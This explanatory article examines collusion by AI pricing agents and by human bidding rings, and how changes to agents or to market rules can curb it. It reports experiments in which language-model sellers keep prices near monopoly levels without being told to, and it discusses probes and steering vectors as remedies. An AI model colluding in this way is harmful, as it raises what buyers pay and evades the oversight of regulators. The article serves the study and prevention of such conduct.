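# Stopping Collusion Among AI Agents: Changing the Agent or Changing the Market Rules

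## What keeps collusion going, and two places to intervene

Rivals collude when they jointly obtain better terms than competition would give them, at the expense of the other side of the market. Colluding sellers charge their customers more, and colluding bidders pay the seller less. The familiar form involves an agreement, as in a price-fixing cartel or a bidding ring, whose members agree not to compete with one another in an auction. In tacit collusion, rivals sustain the better terms without any agreement or messages, by reacting to one another's past prices or bids. Competition law in the large economies punishes collusive agreements but mostly does not punish tacit collusion.

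Firms have used software to set prices for decades, first in hotels and airlines and later on online marketplaces. Some now use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) lists Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu among the recent adopters of generative AI pricing tools. The paper's experiments show that two pricing agents built on these models can keep prices well above the competitive level without being told to.

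An agent-side fix for collusion changes the AI agent's instructions, memory, weights, learning rule or internal computations. A market-side fix leaves the agents as they are and changes the market's rules, payoffs, information or membership. Comparing the two requires explaining why collusion lasts even though every colluding firm has a reason to break it.

### Why a colluding seller does not undercut

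Suppose two sellers both charge a high price. Either one could earn more that day by cutting its price a little and taking many of the other's customers, but the prospect of low prices afterwards deters it. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, sets two conditions for the threat of retaliation to work. The cheater must lose more from the retaliation than it gained by cheating, and the other firms must find it in their own interest to retaliate.

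The simplest threat that meets the second condition is a permanent return to the competitive, or Nash, price, at which no firm gains by changing its own price in a single round. Once both sellers expect that price, neither can do better by charging a different one, so the threat is credible. Economists call this strategy the grim trigger.

Whether it deters depends on patience. The discount factor, δ, is the weight from 0 to 1 that a player puts on next round's profit relative to this round's. Let C be a seller's profit per round while collusion lasts, D its profit in the round when it cheats, and N its profit under competition. Sticking to the high price forever is worth

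C + δC + δ²C + … = C / (1 − δ).

Cheating brings D once and N in every later round, which is worth

D + δN / (1 − δ).

Collusion lasts if the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and collecting the terms in δ gives

δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − N).

The numerator is the extra profit a seller makes by cheating for one round instead of colluding. The denominator is the seller's total profit from that round of cheating minus the competitive profit. The closer the ratio is to 1, the more patient sellers have to be to keep colluding, and at 1 or above no amount of patience is enough.

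### The pricing game behind most of the AI experiments

Most experiments with AI sellers use a game that Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, took from standard industrial economics. Two firms sell similar but not identical products, each unit costs 1 to make, and both set their prices at the same moment in every round. Demand follows a "logit" formula, which in the scaling of Fish and colleagues reads

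units sold by firm 1 = 100 × e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1].

The 2 stands for product quality, the 0.25 for how different the two products are, and the lone 1 for customers who buy neither. The competitive price is 1.473, and the monopoly price, which maximises the firms' total profit, is 1.925. A firm whose rival charges 1.925 does best by charging about 1.66.

| Situation | Own price | Rival's price | Units sold | Profit per round |
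|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 1.473 | 1.473 | 47.1 | 22.30 |
| Both collude | 1.925 | 1.925 | 36.5 | 33.75 |
| Cheating on the rival | 1.66 | 1.925 | 62.2 | 41.17 |
| Cheated by the rival | 1.925 | 1.66 | 21.7 | 20.1 |

The threshold is therefore (41.17 − 33.75) / (41.17 − 22.30) = 7.42 / 18.87, or about 0.39, which matches the figure of about 40% that Calvano and colleagues give. A firm that cheats gains 7.42 once and loses 11.45 in every later round, so even a firm that values next round's profit at half of today's should keep the price up.

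Milder punishments sustain collusion only if the sellers are more patient. If the sellers compete for one round after a price cut and then resume colluding, the condition becomes 7.42 ≤ 11.45δ, so δ must be at least 0.65. With two rounds of punishment, δ must be at least 0.45.

### Two yardsticks that can disagree

Researchers report how collusive an outcome is using two measures that are not interchangeable. Both equal 0 under competition and 1 under monopoly. The profit gain is (average profit − 22.30) / (33.75 − 22.30), and the price index is (average price − 1.473) / (1.925 − 1.473).

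When Fish and colleagues reran their experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, the average price was 1.79 and the average profit was 27.19. These correspond to a price index of 0.70 and a profit gain of only 0.43. If both sellers had kept their prices at 1.79, the profit gain would have been about 0.89, so prices must have varied across rounds, sellers or runs, which reduced profit.

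The gap between the price index and the profit gain can be far wider. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, Riemer and colleagues (2026) told agents running on a small DeepSeek model to maximise profit and avoid collusion. The average price was 1.900, a price index of 0.94, while the profit gain was 0.188. Judged by profit, the instruction nearly worked, but buyers were still paying close to the monopoly price.

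### How the AI problem was found

Calvano and colleagues studied Q-learning, an older and much simpler kind of AI than a language model. A Q-learning seller keeps a table of the estimated long-run value of each price it could charge, given both sellers' prices in the previous round. With 15 possible prices, the table has 3,375 cells. In each round the seller either picks the price with the highest estimate or tries one at random, then updates a single cell. The random trials become rarer over time. The seller starts with no knowledge of the market and can communicate with its rival only through prices.

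After training, the average profit gain was 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four. The economists count high prices as collusion only if rewards and punishments sustain them, and a pair of programs might have failed to learn that undercutting is profitable. So they forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price in response, both stayed low for a few rounds, and in most cases prices returned to the old level after five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the punishment made the cut unprofitable. The programs never learned the grim trigger, which punishes a price cut permanently. With so much random experimentation, it would have trapped both sellers in a price war, and the strategies that survived used only temporary punishment.

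Two further tests support this reading. Programs without memory, which cannot punish, earned only slightly more than competitive profits. When the researchers lowered the discount factor to 0.35, just under the threshold worked out above, the profit gain fell to 16%, and the coarse grid of prices could account for up to 12 of those 16 points.

The obvious objection was that, at typical settings, the programs needed around 850,000 rounds to settle, which few firms would tolerate. That objection doesn't apply to language models, because they are already trained. Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents play the same game for 300 rounds. Each agent knew its cost and a price ceiling, saw the last 100 rounds of prices along with its own sales and profits, and could leave written plans and insights for its next turn. It did not know the demand formula or that its rival was a machine. The work first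 circulated in January 2024 and appeared at the ACM Conference on Economics and Computation in 2026.

The researchers compared two wordings of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. Both made long-run profit the top priority. The first, P1, added that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". The second, P2, encouraged risky experiments and reminded the agent that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Both led to prices above the competitive level, but P1's were much higher, sometimes above even the monopoly price, and its profits were close to the monopoly maximum. P1 agents already knew what P2's reminder said. When asked directly whether undercutting sells more, they answered yes in all 20 trials. The reminder therefore seems to have changed what the model attended to.

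In their written plans, P1 agents mentioned avoiding price wars more often. To test whether such sentences affected the price, Fish and colleagues rewound the finished runs to an early round, replaced one agent's plan with a sentence warning against a price war, erased its other notes and had it set a price again. Over 3,024 such trials, the price rose by 0.039 on average. Sentences recommending undercutting lowered it by 0.038, so erasing the notes cannot explain the effect. The effect is small compared with the gap of 0.452 between the competitive and monopoly prices.

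The evidence that these agents punish one another is weaker than it was for Q-learning agents. In a regression on the P1 runs, an agent's price moved by about 0.10 for each unit of change in its rival's previous price, and under P2 by about 0.02. At the P1 rate, an agent would first respond to a rival's cut from 1.925 to 1.66 by lowering its own price by less than 0.03, far too little to make cheating unprofitable. An average over many rounds may hide sharper reactions to large cuts. A language model may also keep its price up because it predicts that a cut would start a price war, when in fact its rival would never start one.

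Models also behave differently from one another. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and again found higher prices under P1. But only about 5% of the P1 runs went above the monopoly price, and the average P2 price was below the competitive one.

### What each remedy acts on

A change in market rules can make collusion harder to sustain by raising the threshold in the condition δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − N), most directly by lowering C. Suppose a regulator imposes an expected penalty of 5 per round on each colluding seller in the logit game, and a seller who undercuts avoids it. C falls from 33.75 to 28.75, and the threshold rises from 0.39 to 0.66. At a penalty of 11.45, colluding earns no more than competing, and the threshold reaches 1.

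Collusion is also harder to sustain with more sellers. A third identical firm in the logit game raises the threshold to about 0.49, since each firm has a smaller share to protect and more customers to steal. For identical products, Ivaldi and colleagues calculate a threshold of 1 − 1/n for n firms, which is 1/2 for two firms. The prospect of entry also makes collusion harder. If a newcomer forces competitive prices in half of all future rounds, the two-firm threshold rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

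Other rules delay or weaken the punishment for cheating. In the same model, firms that meet only in every fourth period need a discount factor of 0.84 to sustain collusion. The United States government has bought vaccines in bulk partly because large, infrequent contracts raise the reward for cheating and delay the punishment. Secrecy also works against collusion, because a firm that cannot see its rivals' prices cannot tell whether it lost sales to a price cut or to weak demand. Disclosure is therefore an awkward remedy, since publishing prices may help buyers compare them but also helps a cartel catch members that cheat.

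The choice of auction format can make collusion harder to sustain. In a first-price auction, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A ring of colluding bidders in a first-price auction needs its chosen winner to bid low, so another member can win the item at a low price with a slightly higher bid. In a second-price auction, the chosen winner can bid everything the item is worth to it, and a member who values the item less gains nothing by outbidding it. A seller can also limit how much a ring saves by setting a reserve price, the lowest price at which it will sell.

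AI bidders are as sensitive to wording as AI sellers. Fish and colleagues had pairs of GPT-4 agents bid in repeated first-price auctions for an item worth the same to both, where competition should leave them no profit. On average, agents reminded that low bids mean low payments each kept 11.5% of the item's value, compared with 0.6% for agents reminded that high bids win more often.

An agent-side fix leaves D, C and N where they are and changes how the agent responds to them. The simplest fix is an instruction, but the results so far are not encouraging. Fish and colleagues tried to make their GPT-4 agents less patient by adding a sentence to the prompt saying that profit received sooner is always preferable. Lowering the discount factor in the code had worked for Q-learning programs, but with GPT-4 the average price was 1.685 with the added sentence and 1.689 without it. The agents also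 mentioned price wars more often in their plans when the sentence was included.

More recent methods use the model's activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally while it processes text. A steering vector is a fixed direction that researchers add to the activations to shift the model's behaviour. They usually derive it by contrasting examples of the behaviour they want with examples of the behaviour they don't. A probe is a simple classifier trained to recognise a property, such as deception, from the activations without changing them. Researchers often grade a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random example with the property above a random example without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe can lower prices only when somebody acts on its alarm, for instance by fining the owner or removing the agent, so it affects the market through detection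 and punishment.

Prices can stay high even without the threats assumed so far, as Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues proved in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2025). One seller in their model uses a learning rule that guarantees, in hindsight, that it could not have earned more by replacing every use of one price with some other price. If both sellers use this rule, they end up at competitive prices. In the model, however, the other seller ignores its rival and draws its prices at random from a fixed list weighted towards very high ones. Prices then settle near the monopoly level, and neither seller gains by switching algorithms.

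Researchers disagree about what to do with this result. Jason Hartline, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, told Quanta Magazine in *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* that he would ban every pricing algorithm without the guarantee, which would make an agent-side fix a legal requirement. Aaron Roth, who co-wrote the proof, doubts that a regulator can draw such a clear line, because a seller that ignores its rival may simply be unsophisticated. Rules that slow down or weaken retaliation have no effect in such a market, because nobody there retaliates.

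## Bidding rings and the seller's reserve price

Economists first studied collusion at auctions among human bidders. Rings have operated at sales of antiques, stamps, timber and machinery, and in procurement, where firms compete for contracts to build roads or supply schools with milk. Between November 1979 and May 1988, the US Department of Justice filed 319 criminal cases under the main American law against cartels. According to a count cited in *Bids as a Vehicle of (Mis)Information* (Pagnozzi, 2004), 81% of these cases concerned auction markets.

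A seller who suspects a bidding ring seldom has proof and usually cannot choose who bids. The seller can still set the auction format and the reserve price, and these changes to the market rules can work without identifying the ring's members. How well they work depends on how the ring is organised.

### How a ring works

*Collusive Bidder Behavior at Single-Object Second-Price and English Auctions* (Graham and Marshall, 1987) draws on interviews with ring members and with auctioneers who fought them. One retired auctioneer had not attended a sale without a ring in 40 years. A ring sends one serious bidder to the sale, and the other members don't seriously bid against that bidder. Anything the bidder wins belongs to the ring. The members then hold a private auction, called a knockout, and share the difference between the knockout price and the price the seller received.

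Some rings hold the knockout before the sale, and Graham and Marshall model this version for a second-price auction. Each bidder knows what the item is worth to itself but not what it is worth to the others. The values are independent draws from a single distribution that everybody knows. The ring hires an outsider, the ring centre, as its banker, and proceeds in four steps:

1. The centre pays every member the same fixed sum.
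2. Each member secretly reports to the centre what the item is worth to it.
3. The member with the highest report bids that amount at the main auction, and the others stay out.
4. If that member wins, it pays the seller the auction price. It also pays the centre the amount, if any, by which the second-highest report in the ring exceeds that price.

Suppose two ring members value an item at 80 and 60, and the only outsider values it at 30. If everyone bids competitively, the first member wins and pays the seller 60. With the ring, that member wins and pays 30 to the seller and 30 to the centre. It still pays 60 in total, so it has no more reason to misreport its value than a bidder in an ordinary second-price auction. The seller loses 30. The centre's receipts cover its fixed payments on average, though not in every auction.

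If the outsider valued the item at 70, the ring would gain nothing, because the price would be 70 with or without the ring. A ring profits only when it contains the two bidders with the highest values. Graham and Marshall prove that, for any given reserve price, each member's expected profit rises with the size of the ring, and in their model the ring ends up including every bidder.

When some members are known to be weaker than others, equal shares could lead a weak bidder to join just to collect its share. Graham and Marshall found that real rings deal with this by forming rings within the ring. In their example, four members value an item at 10, 7, 6 and 2 above the reserve price. All four share the first 2 of the surplus equally, the three strongest share the next 4, the two strongest share the next 1, and the strongest keeps the last 3. From strongest to weakest, the members receive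 5.33, 2.33, 1.83 and 0.50. Each payoff equals the member's Shapley value, the average amount that member would add to the ring's surplus across all the orders in which the four could join.

A badly designed knockout can hurt the ring's members. Mezzetti (2013), in *Foundations for Research in Collusive Conduct*, describes a ring of 11 wholesale stamp dealers in the 1990s whose losing members received more if they had reported higher values. This gave members a reason to exaggerate, and the ring's agent used those reports to set its bids. Pagnozzi cites evidence that this raised the prices outsiders paid.

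An ascending, or English, auction gives the seller extra information, because the auctioneer sees where the bidding stops before deciding whether to sell. If the ring sent only one bidder, a low stopping price would suggest that the remaining bidder represented a ring and would pay more. The auctioneer could then invent higher bids, a practice called lift-lining. In Graham and Marshall's model, the ring prevents this by having a second member bid against the first, up to a level that imitates an honest losing bid. The auctioneer then learns nothing useful from the stopping price, and the best reserve is the same as in a second-price auction.

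### Rings that can pay their members and rings that cannot

McAfee and McMillan's *Bidding Rings* (1992) distinguishes two kinds of ring in first-price auctions: strong rings, whose members can pay one another and exclude newcomers, and weak rings, whose members cannot make side payments.

A strong ring resells the item among its members. *Auctions and Bid Rigging* (Hendricks, McAfee and Williams, 2014) describes a version for rings that include every bidder. Before the sale, the members hold a first-price auction among themselves, called a knockout. The winner bids the reserve price at the main auction and pays each loser an equal share of the difference between the winning knockout bid and the reserve.

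Suppose two bidders have values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the seller sets no reserve price. Under the payment formula in Mezzetti's lectures, a winner who values the item at 0.9 pays the loser 0.3 and the seller nothing. With a reserve of 0.5, the same winner pays the seller 0.5 and the loser 0.076.

A weak ring has no such way to find out which member values the item most, because nobody gains by admitting to a low value. McAfee and McMillan show that, for a large class of distributions, such a ring can do no better than submit identical bids. Every member whose value exceeds the reserve bids the reserve, and the seller picks a winner at random. With the same two bidders and no reserve, the seller receives nothing from either kind of ring, and each bidder expects a profit of 0.167 from competing, 0.25 in a weak ring and 0.333 in a strong one. Members of the weak ring earn less than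 members of the strong one because half the time the item goes to the bidder who values it less.

Identical bids are also easy to notice. Hendricks and colleagues report that such bids became much less common after the US Federal Trade Commission prosecuted numerous cases in the mid-twentieth century. Rings that bid for many contracts can divide the contracts among their members instead of sharing money. Pesendorfer (2000), in *A Study of Collusion in First-Price Auctions*, examined school milk contracts from the 1980s in Florida and Texas, where courts had convicted firms of rigging bids. One ring divided the market among its members, and the other also used side payments. Both arrangements were nearly optimal for the ring, provided there were enough contracts to divide.

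A famous example of a strong ring is *United States v. Addyston Pipe & Steel*, an 1897 American case that Mezzetti recounts. Six makers of cast-iron pipe held a knockout for the right to win each contract, and the losers deliberately bid higher to protect the winner. In St Louis, Howard-Harrison won with a bid of $24, while two other members bid $24.37 and $24.57. A foundry in Chattanooga could have supplied the pipe profitably at $17 or $18. In procurement, the equivalent of a seller's reserve price is a ceiling on what the buyer will pay. If the ring had accepted a ceiling of $20, the buyer would have saved $4, more than half of the gap between the winning bid and the foundry's price.

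### The best reserve price against a ring

A ring that includes every bidder faces no rival bids, so only the seller's reserve price keeps the sale price above zero. In effect, the seller is making a single buyer a take-it-or-leave-it offer at the reserve price.

Suppose a ring has k members, their values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an unsold item is worth nothing to the seller. The ring buys at the reserve r if at least one member values the item at r or more. Each value falls below r with probability r, so all of them do with probability r^k. The seller's expected revenue is

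r × (1 − r^k).

A small rise in r brings in more from each sale but makes a sale less likely. The two effects balance where the derivative, 1 − (k + 1)r^k, equals zero. The best reserve is therefore

r = (1/(k + 1))^(1/k).

This gives 0.5 for a single bidder and 0.577 for a ring of two. The best reserve against any number of competing bidders with these values is also 0.5.

Now suppose the two bidders compete, each bidding honestly in a second-price auction. If only one of them values the item above r, the seller receives r. If both do, it receives the lower of the two values. Its expected revenue is 1/3 + r² − (4/3)r³.

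| Reserve | Revenue if the two compete | Revenue if they form a ring |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.333 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.417 | 0.375 |
| 0.577 | 0.410 | 0.385 |

Without a reserve price, the ring leaves the seller with no revenue. A reserve of 0.5, which this seller should set even if it trusts the bidders, recovers most of the loss. Raising the reserve to 0.577 increases revenue by only 0.010 if there is a ring and reduces it by 0.007 if there isn't. Of these two reserves, the seller should choose the higher one if it thinks a ring is at least 40% likely.

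Larger rings call for higher reserves, and the seller has more at stake:

| Bidders, all in the ring | Best reserve | Chance of no sale | Revenue from the ring | Best revenue under competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.577 | 33% | 0.385 | 0.417 |
| 3 | 0.630 | 25% | 0.472 | 0.531 |
| 5 | 0.699 | 17% | 0.582 | 0.672 |
| 10 | 0.787 | 9% | 0.715 | 0.818 |

Even with the best reserve price, the seller earns 0.032 less than competitive revenue with two bidders and 0.103 less with ten. The reserve limits what the bidders gain from colluding, but they still collude.

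Outsiders do part of the reserve's work when the ring is incomplete. Graham and Marshall give a general condition for the best reserve when K of N bidders belong to the ring. For evenly spread values it reduces to

1 + (N − K)r^(K−1) = (2N − K + 1)r^K.

With five bidders, the seller's optimal reserve price is 0.50 if nobody colludes, 0.54 for a ring of two, 0.60 for three, 0.65 for four and 0.70 for all five.

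Once the seller raises the reserve price in response to a small ring, its members can earn less than they would by competing. Two competing bidders who face a reserve of 0.5 expect a profit of 0.083 each. If they form a ring and the seller raises the reserve to 0.577, they expect 0.077 each. Promising to compete doesn't easily solve the problem, because if the seller believed them and kept the reserve at 0.5, they would expect to earn more by colluding (0.104 each). Graham and Marshall compare this to a prisoner's dilemma. When bidders' values are evenly spread, it arises in all-inclusive rings of fewer than five bidders.

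### What can go wrong with a reserve

These calculations assume that the seller knows how the values are distributed. Suppose it sets a reserve price of 0.577 against a ring of two because it believes the values run from 0 to 1, but they run from 0 to 0.8. It then fails to sell 52% of the time and earns 10% less than it could have. If the values run from 0 to 1.5, it sells more often but too cheaply, and earns 15% less than it could have. If no bidder values the item above 0.5, it never sells.

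The seller also has to guess the size of the ring. With five bidders, a reserve of 0.5 against an all-inclusive ring earns 0.484 when 0.582 was possible. The opposite mistake costs less, since a reserve of 0.699 against five honest competitors earns 0.639 when 0.672 was possible. A seller choosing between these two reserves should prefer the higher one if it thinks the ring is at least 25% likely. Graham and Marshall avoid the guesswork by assuming that the seller can work out which ring would form in response to each reserve, whereas a real seller has to rely on experience and suspicion.

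Lost sales reduce the total value the auction creates, as well as the seller's revenue. In the two-bidder example, a reserve of 0.577 leaves some items unsold that would have been worth an average of 0.128 per auction to their buyers, or 19% of the value the auction could have created. With no reserve, no value is lost, but a strong ring keeps all of it.

Some buyers and sellers cannot credibly refuse to trade. Hendricks and colleagues describe Porter and Zona's study of highway contracts on Long Island between 1979 and 1985. New York's transportation department put 186 contracts worth about $120 million out to tender. It funded 185 and awarded each to the lowest bidder. Colluding contractors could therefore expect to keep nearly everything they added to the winning bid. A price ceiling that the department was unwilling to enforce would not have changed this. A seller has the same problem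 if bidders expect it to offer an unsold item again at a lower reserve.

### Why the auction format matters

A reserve price limits what a ring gains, and the auction format can give ring members a reason to break their agreement. Robinson (1985), in *Collusion and the Choice of Auction*, showed that rings are stable in ascending auctions but not in first-price sealed-bid auctions.

In the earlier example, two ring members value the item at 0.9 and 0.6, and there is no reserve. In a second-price auction, the chosen winner bids 0.9. The other member could win only by bidding more, and would then pay 0.9 for an item it values at 0.6. In a first-price auction, the chosen winner bids almost nothing, so the other member can bid slightly more, win the item and gain nearly 0.6. That is about twice the 0.3 it would have received for staying out. A reserve of 0.5 reduces the gain from cheating to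 about 0.1 and the payment for staying out to 0.076, so cheating is still more profitable.

The difference also appears in the condition for lasting collusion, δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − N). In a second-price auction, a member's profit from cheating, D, is no higher than its profit from colluding, C, so the ring can work even if its members have no patience and never meet again. In a first-price auction, D exceeds C, so the ring needs some other way to keep its members from cheating.

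A ring's success may depend on its control over its members' bids. In *Bidder collusion*, Marshall and Marx (2006) compared rings that can only recommend bids with rings that can enforce them, for instance by submitting every member's bid. Their main results are for rings that don't include every bidder. A ring that only recommends bids can eliminate all competition among its members in a second-price auction but not in a first-price one. A ring that enforces bids can do so in both, as long as its members earn more by colluding than by competing.

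Without enforcement, a ring in a first-price auction has to submit at least two serious bids. If the chosen winner bids low, another member will outbid it. If the ring tells the winner to bid higher, the winner will want to lower its bid unless another member bids just below it. In one of Marshall and Marx's examples, the first ring member values the item at 1, the second usually at 0.75 but sometimes at 0.5, and an outsider at 0.25. The members know each other's values. The ring saves money only when the second member's value is 0.5, because the first can then bid 0.5 instead of the 0.75 it would bid under competition. Even then, the second member has to bid just below 0.5.

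This result suggests that a seller could look for rings by checking for bids that are close together and well above the reserve. Mezzetti presents data on 434 US Forest Service timber auctions between 1983 and 1992. In 43 of them, two bids were within 1% of each other and at least 20% above the reserve. In one sale with a reserve of $21,272, the top two bids were $62,270 and $62,072. Honest bidders with similar values may also bid close together, so a seller would need other evidence to accuse anyone.

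Even a ring that controls its members' bids can lose that control if members can bid under other names. A member told to stay out of a first-price auction can use a stand-in, called a shill, to win the item. Marshall and Marx find that shills reduce a ring's profit in first-price auctions but don't affect it in second-price auctions.

Outsiders also weaken a ring in a first-price auction. As Hendricks and colleagues explain, the ring's lower bid sometimes lets an outsider win an item that a ring member would otherwise have won. An outsider may therefore earn more by staying out of the ring than by joining it. In an ascending auction, the ring captures all the gains from its collusion, so an outsider does not have this reason to stay out.

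In *Bidding rings and the design of anti-collusive measures for auctions and procurements*, Kovacic, Marshall and colleagues advise sellers who fear collusion to use first-price sealed bids. Klemperer (2002) considered a compromise, the "Anglo-Dutch" auction, which adds a final sealed-bid stage to an ascending auction.

Experiments with people give less support for this advice. Agranov and Yariv (2017), in *Collusion through Communication in Auctions*, ran one-shot first-price and second-price auctions in the laboratory. Participants could talk before bidding and, in some versions, transfer money, but they could not make binding promises. Talk alone lowered prices only a little. When participants could also transfer money, the item sold for roughly the minimum price in more than 70% of the auctions. The effects were similar in both formats, although a ring member had much more to gain from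 cheating in a first-price auction. The experiments did not test whether software bidders would resist that temptation as often.

Colluding bidders can still break their promises to share the gains. *The Vulnerability of Auctions to Bidder Collusion* (Marshall and Marx, 2009) describes a federal timber auction in March 1985 in which three companies agreed that one of them, Astoria Plywood, would win and share the logs with the others. Astoria won, but the logs were never divided as agreed. The head of Hoh River Timber, which had not received its share, became the government's main witness at the trial. Marshall and Marx argue that sellers can make bidders more likely to break such promises, for example by concealing who has registered to bid. They conclude that with suitable rules, even ascending and second-price auctions can withstand some kinds of collusion.

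Rings may also fail to form when an item, such as an oil field, is worth the same to every bidder but nobody knows exactly how much. Hendricks, Porter and Tan (2008), in *Bidding rings and the winner's curse*, show that a company with encouraging geological data may do better bidding alone. In a ring, it would pay the seller less but would have to pay members with less encouraging data, who can demand a lot for their cooperation without worrying about overpaying for the field. They offer this as a possible explanation for why joint bids were rare in federal offshore oil auctions between 1954 and 1970, even though joint bidding was legal.

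### Auctions designed to be collusion-proof

A seller can also try to write rules under which a ring has nothing to gain. *Collusion under Asymmetric Information*, a 1997 article by Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort, studies this problem for a principal, such as a regulator or a buyer, who deals with two agents. The agents do not know each other's private information, so their secret agreement has to give each of them a reason to be honest with the other, and the principal can exploit that difficulty. In the article's model, collusion does not harm a principal who can use any contract, but it can harm one whose contract must treat the agents identically.

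Yeon-Koo Che and Jinwoo Kim extended the result to a much wider range of settings in their 2006 paper *Robustly Collusion-Proof Implementation*. Their central idea is to fix the total that colluding agents pay for each outcome, so the agents cannot lower it by coordinating their reports.

In the two-bidder example, the seller first asks each bidder to commit to taking part. It then charges the pair a total of 0.042 whatever happens, plus 0.5 if the item sells. The rules divide this bill according to the bidders' reports, so that honest reporting is worthwhile for each of them.

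If the two bidders now collude, they can avoid the 0.5 only by not buying. Together they want to buy exactly when the higher of their values exceeds 0.5, and to give the item to the bidder who values it more. The best competitive auction produces the same outcome. The item sells three-quarters of the time, so the 0.5 brings in 0.375 on average. With the 0.042, the seller earns 0.417, which is as much as it could earn if the bidders competed and more than the 0.385 it could get from the ring with a reserve alone.

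The scheme depends on three strong assumptions. The seller must know the distribution of values to calculate the fixed charge and how to divide it. The bidders must care only about their average profit, because they sometimes pay even when nothing sells. Most importantly, each bidder must commit to taking part before the two can coordinate. If they can instead compare values first and stay away together, they will take part only when the higher value exceeds 0.542, the total price of the item. The seller's revenue then falls to 0.383, slightly less than it would have earned with the simple reserve of 0.577.

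Che and Kim addressed this weakness in a 2009 article, *Optimal Collusion-Proof Auctions*, in which rings can coordinate their participation as well as their bids. Bidders still do not know one another's values, which can again protect the seller. The seller can match the revenue of the best competitive auction if at least one bidder stays outside the ring, if there are several separate rings, or if the best auction would leave the item unsold often enough. This protection fails when a ring's members have already learned one another's values. The ring then behaves like a single buyer, and the seller can do no better than name a price.

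### A laboratory test of an anti-collusion format

In *Fighting collusion in auctions*, Hu, Offerman and Onderstal (2011) tested the Amsterdam auction, in which the highest losing bidder receives a premium for pushing up the price. A bidder with little hope of winning therefore has a reason to keep bidding, which makes it harder for a ring to buy the item cheaply.

The economists compared this format with the English auction and the first-price sealed-bid auction, in one setting where every bidder could join the ring and another where only some could. They chose what Hu and colleagues call the toughest case for the auctioneer, in which a member cannot betray the ring after joining. This assumption removes the main theoretical advantage of the first-price format and leaves only the question of whether bidders want to form a ring.

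The Amsterdam auction produced less collusion than the two standard formats. It also raised more money when some bidders were much stronger than others, but had no clear revenue advantage when bidders were similar. A seller would therefore have most reason to use it when one strong bidder faces several weak ones, because the premium can keep the weak bidders competing when they might otherwise accept a payment to stay away.

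## Disclosure and price floors in repeated auctions

Bidders who meet repeatedly can enforce collusion without a ring centre or a contract by punishing a cheat at the next sale or in the next round of the same sale. To do this, they need to see one another's bids and be able to hurt a cheat. An auctioneer can limit what they see by publishing less about the bidding, as the United States did in its sales of radio spectrum. A government buying construction work can limit the punishment by refusing very low bids, as several Japanese cities did, though they were not trying to fight collusion.

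### Messages in the last three digits

In August 1996 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses radio spectrum in the United States, began auctioning 1,479 mobile-phone licences, three in each of 493 local markets. Bidding stayed open on every licence until a round passed with no bids on any of them. The auction ended in January 1997, after 276 rounds. After each round, according to the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (1998), the FCC showed all bidders the amount and time of every bid and who had made it.

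Two of the bidders, Mercury PCS II and High Plains Wireless, both wanted a licence for Lubbock, Texas. High Plains had also held the highest bid on a licence for neighbouring Amarillo since round 68. The FCC gave every market a number, which was 264 for Lubbock and 013 for Amarillo. From round 117 the two companies bid as follows:

| Round | Bidder | Licence | Bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 117 | Mercury | Lubbock | $1,375,013 |
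| 118 | High Plains | Lubbock | $1,513,100 |
| 119 | Mercury | Lubbock | $1,664,000 |
| 120 | High Plains | Lubbock | $1,830,101 |
| 121 | Mercury | Amarillo | $1,615,264 |
| 122 | High Plains | Amarillo | $1,777,101 |
| 123 | Mercury | Lubbock | $1,922,013 |
| 124 | High Plains | Lubbock | $2,114,100 |
| 125 | Mercury | Amarillo | $1,866,264 |
| 126 | High Plains | Amarillo | $2,053,100 |
| 127 | Mercury | Lubbock | $2,326,013 |

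Mercury's bid in round 117 ended in Amarillo's market number. The Justice Department read this as a warning that Mercury would retaliate by bidding against High Plains in Amarillo if High Plains kept bidding on Lubbock. High Plains kept bidding, and in round 121 Mercury outbid it in Amarillo, ending the bid in Lubbock's market number to show why. After Mercury retaliated a second time, High Plains never bid on Lubbock again, although the department concluded that it had been willing to pay more. Mercury never bid on Amarillo again.

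To keep Amarillo, High Plains had to offer at least $437,836 more than it had before the first attack. Mercury also took a risk, because High Plains could have stopped bidding on Amarillo and left Mercury to buy the licence or pay a penalty for withdrawing its bid.

Without the digits, High Plains might have misunderstood a bid on Amarillo. A company might bid there because it had wanted the licence all along, had changed its plans or had spotted a bargain. It might also bid only to keep its bidding rights, which the FCC cut for companies that sat out. The digits removed this doubt and could add no more than $999 to a bid.

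Peter Cramton and Jesse Schwartz studied the whole auction in *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions* (2002). Only a small fraction of the bidders commonly used codes or retaliatory bids, but those bidders won more than 40% of the spectrum and paid significantly less for what they won. They may also have differed from the rest in other ways that explain part of the discount.

### Penalties, software and hidden names

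High Plains complained to the FCC on 26 November 1996, during the auction. Mercury did not deny using the numbers, but called them a "common practice" among the bidders and said they broke no rule. The FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (1997) found evidence of signalling in nine of the 32 markets where Mercury had won licences. The agency granted the other 23 licences on conditions and held back the nine.

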